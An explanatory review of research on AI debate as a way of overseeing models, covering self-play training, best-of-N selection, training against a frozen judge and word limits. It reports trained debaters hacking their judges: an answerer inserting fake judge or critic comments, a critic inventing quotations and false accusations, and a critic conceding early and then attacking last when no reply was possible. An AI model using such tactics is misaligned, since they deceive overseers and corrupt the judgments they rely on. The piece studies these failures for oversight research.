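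*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added a round of rebuttal in 2024. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they wrote their speeches simultaneously in each of the two rounds. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then generated pairs of speeches for the same side and learned to prefer the one that left the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in that side. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants the same way produced no such gain.

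The paper also tried to measure refutation separately by comparing debate with double consultancy, in which neither advocate responds to the other. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so hearing both sides seems to matter more than hearing them answer each other. But only in debate did the judge become more accurate as the advocates became more persuasive. This suggests that refutation becomes more useful with training, but the evidence is weak because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, which could explain the different trend.

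The rebuttals were not always informative. In one debate between fully trained copies, about why a family is travelling, both debaters open their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who can't read the story has to decide between two identical accusations using a few quoted lines.

### Selecting answers with and without a rebuttal

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment approximated them with best-of-N selection, which samples many speeches and favours those the judge scores highest. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, as the judge. Arcadia Alignment repeated them with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with two other judges.

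The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step). Sonnet 4.6 solved each question on some of its attempts but no more than 60%, which left room for selection to help.

For each question, the team sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to about 52,500 speeches and cost about $500 per question. The judge replied to each transcript with one word, "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the transcript's score. An answer's value was its average score over the critiques in AB, and over the critiques and rebuttals in ABA. To make the critic stronger, the team gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the score most.

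The effect of selection can be calculated without drawing new samples. If the team draws n answers at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best, the answer ranked r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw, and there is a 65% chance that the selected answer is one of the top five. Moderate selection is therefore enough to show whether the answers the judge likes best are correct.

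When the judge saw only the answers, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge's decisions were useful for selecting answers there even without a critic.

| Task | Selecting on the judge's view of the answer alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal |
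|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More wins, lower accuracy | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy again |
| Puzzles | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy again |
| Lean proofs | Signs of judge hacking | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy, more wins |

Arcadia Alignment concludes that deeper debates resist judge hacking better. The evidence for the critique is fairly consistent, but for the rebuttal, only the ten programming problems clearly support the conclusion. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal made the judge accept more answers while the selected answers got worse, which is the pattern expected from judge hacking. This is possibly because the judge could not run the proofs. In a rebuttal, the proposer can insist that a lemma exists or that a command finishes the proof, and its instructions forbade it to concede. A second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that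 Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, showed similar trends, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the puzzles.

The extra speeches also use more computation. As a control, the team let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained, then used its answer without a debate. Debate did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but the control doesn't separate the effect of a rebuttal's content from the effect of giving the judge more text.

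The judge scored each answer once when it stood alone, 50 times with critiques and 1,000 times with rebuttals. Averaging these scores cancels some of the judge's random errors, so deeper debates would give more accurate scores even if the extra speeches were no more informative. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that this effect was large, and that choosing the strongest critiques added little except on programming tasks with rebuttals. A training run that samples one rebuttal per critique would lose much of the benefit of averaging.

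Arcadia Alignment also tested self-play, in which both debaters improve against each other. Optimising the critic along with the proposer made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy, compared with using the critic's ordinary speeches. Optimising the rebuttals made no significant difference either. In debates with rebuttals on the programming problems, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly once selection among the answers was strong, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm it. With so few questions, the experiments could easily have missed a small benefit.

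One programming example shows how selecting a better critique can change the judge's confidence, and how a rebuttal might reverse that change. The program was supposed to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two leaves, its formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the debater worked through this case and wrongly agreed with 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In a stronger critique, the debater claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

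The winning critique was right to reject the program, but its correction of 4 was wrong. The right number is 5, because the walk reaches the first leaf in one step and then takes four more on average to reach the other, since each two-step attempt succeeds half the time. A proposer could truthfully point out the critique's error and might save a faulty program that way. The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, for cost reasons. Critics often raised several false objections in public before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one.

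### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full training experiment in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both the answerer, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

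The team sampled the judge eight times per debate. Alice's reward, r, was the share of judgments in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. Both debaters could reason privately before speaking. The team used the correct answers to measure progress but not to reward the debaters, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
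|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's answer (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the answer and Bob's critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

The critique therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The difference after the peak may matter more in practice. In A, Alice's accuracy declined as her reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. In AB, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they couldn't know when to stop an A run.

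The hacking in A was crude. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or by Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one late example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives just after lunch and is the first to be typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She added that "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic was taking part, and the judge accepted the answer. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, so the total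 is

Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704.

A critic could have explained this mistake in one sentence. In AB, Bob sometimes found errors of this kind. In one problem, Alice's minimum depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots, and Bob pointed out that at her chosen value it had only one real root. The judge checked this and rejected her answer. According to the formal theory, a rebuttal is unnecessary when the critique ends in a claim the judge can verify, as this one did.

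Bob also learned less useful habits. His attacks on steps that Alice had skipped often exposed real gaps, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He often conceded that Alice was right at first, but rarely did by the end. He learned the same behaviour whether he was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice, because the reward outweighed the instructions.

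The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than the published 99.9% probability that AB is better. That calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the certainty. The experiment had three runs of A, four of AB and one with correct answers as the reward. The AB runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training alone could delay hacking, though it less easily explains the higher peak. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower training.

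The results also conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary prompted critic is enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already writes, while training can produce new kinds of answer that get past a fixed critic. This seems the most likely reason for the disagreement, although the two studies also used different critic models.

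Another preliminary result is relevant to debates without replies. The team showed the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side and rewarded the one it preferred. The judge sees two competing statements, as in a single-turn debate, except that both may give the same answer. Alice hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution at a time, so at least in this case, comparing two statements could not replace having someone criticise them.

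### A rebuttal for a judge with little room to think

With the standard judge, ABA did no better than AB in preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues think this was because the judge already performed well with a critique alone. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself.

Under these conditions the rebuttal did help. The judge's verdicts stayed closest to the truth in ABA, then in AB, and deteriorated fastest in A. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Alice was almost as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and only a critique. In these two setups, the judges' verdicts also deteriorated at about the same rate, although the weakened judge's were less accurate to begin with.

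This is the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can matter in training, but the protocols differ in more than the rebuttal. Each training example improves one randomly chosen speech, so Alice's solutions receive all of the training in A, about half in AB and about a third in ABA. If more training on solutions leads to more hacking, this difference alone would push the results towards the observed order. Alice also speaks last in ABA, although the judge is instructed to ignore who spoke last.

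In AB with the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, emphasising his accusations with bold type and capitals. His valid objections nearly always concerned copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. In ABA, Alice responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of her own, but the judge focused more on the mathematical details than in AB, and Alice's original solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a "tentative positive update" for additional turns, but admit that neither Bob's critiques nor Alice's rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

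The invented quotations suggest how a rebuttal could help such a judge. The real solution is in the transcript, so once Alice denies having written a line, the judge only has to check whether it is there, which takes much less reasoning than solving the problem. Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges gained nothing from rebuttals, perhaps because settling the disputes required tracing a program, which those judges did badly even when they tried. A judge that can reason but has no room to may benefit more from being told where to look.

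A published example of a successful rebuttal is less convincing. The problem is to find x + y when y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. Alice correctly derived x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. Bob told the judge to examine her derivative carefully but did not identify an error. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for her. In a short explanation, the judge mentioned the final calculation but not the derivative, so it might well have reached the same verdict without the rebuttal. In another example, the standard judge worked through the algebra itself and dismissed a baseless objection without a reply from Alice.

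Alice could also improve while the judge was being misled. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. When they also told Bob to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy hardly changed. A protocol can therefore train a good answerer and a dishonest critic at the same time, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on the critic afterwards.

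### Word limits and what they cost

The AB results all depended on limiting the length of Bob's speeches. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long objections. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward no longer depends on the quality of her solution. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

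They set limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, stated them in the instructions, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. Alice's peak accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The limits also applied to Alice's rebuttals but not to her solutions, so she always had more space than Bob to make her case.

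A short word limit works well when a solution contains one clear mistake, as with the missing arrival times for letter 9. It works less well when the critic has to explain a subtle error to a judge who lacks the necessary concepts. The long honest explanations in the 2020 physics debates would not have fit into 100 words. The limit prevents Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also leave him too little room to make himself understood.

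Even with a limit, it is hard to learn to persuade a judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on fixed solutions and gave him access to the correct verdicts. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's opinions were too noisy or too hard to change. If so, making the critic more capable or giving it more turns would not necessarily help much.

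### A critic with the last word

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters on an easier set of competition problems. The answerer became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to defeat correct answers with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

That experiment compared a two-speech version, AB, with a four-speech version, in which the critic spoke again after the answerer's rebuttal. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, training with either version produced more accurate answers than training on the judge's view of the answer alone, but less accurate answers than training on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods hardly differed. Each method had only one run, so the differences between them are uncertain.

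In the four-speech version, the critic learned to call the answer correct in its first speech, which left the answerer with nothing to rebut. It then condemned the answer in its final speech, when the answerer could no longer reply, so the decisive attack went unanswered even though this debate has more rounds than ABA. The Llama judge increasingly rejected correct answers, and its reliability fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. Simultaneous closing speeches or a penalty for objections that the answerer shows to be false might reduce the problem.

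Answers could improve even though the judge rejected so many correct ones because, as Arcadia Alignment notes, the verdicts only have to stay informative on average for training. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. It is mistaken about 90% of the correct answers, yet a correct answer still receives five times as much reward on average. If the critic eventually wins every debate, that difference in reward disappears.

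Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task's difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems and judge solutions to them, which they think is why the other team had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters.

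These differences may well have mattered, but neither experiment isolates them. The speeches in the Qwen experiment could be several times longer than Bob's, and the critic always spoke last. The judge was also much weaker in one of the two settings. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, Bob also dominated the debate when his speeches had no length limit, even though the problems were hard and the models capable. The word limit is therefore at least as likely as the difficulty of the problems to explain their better result.
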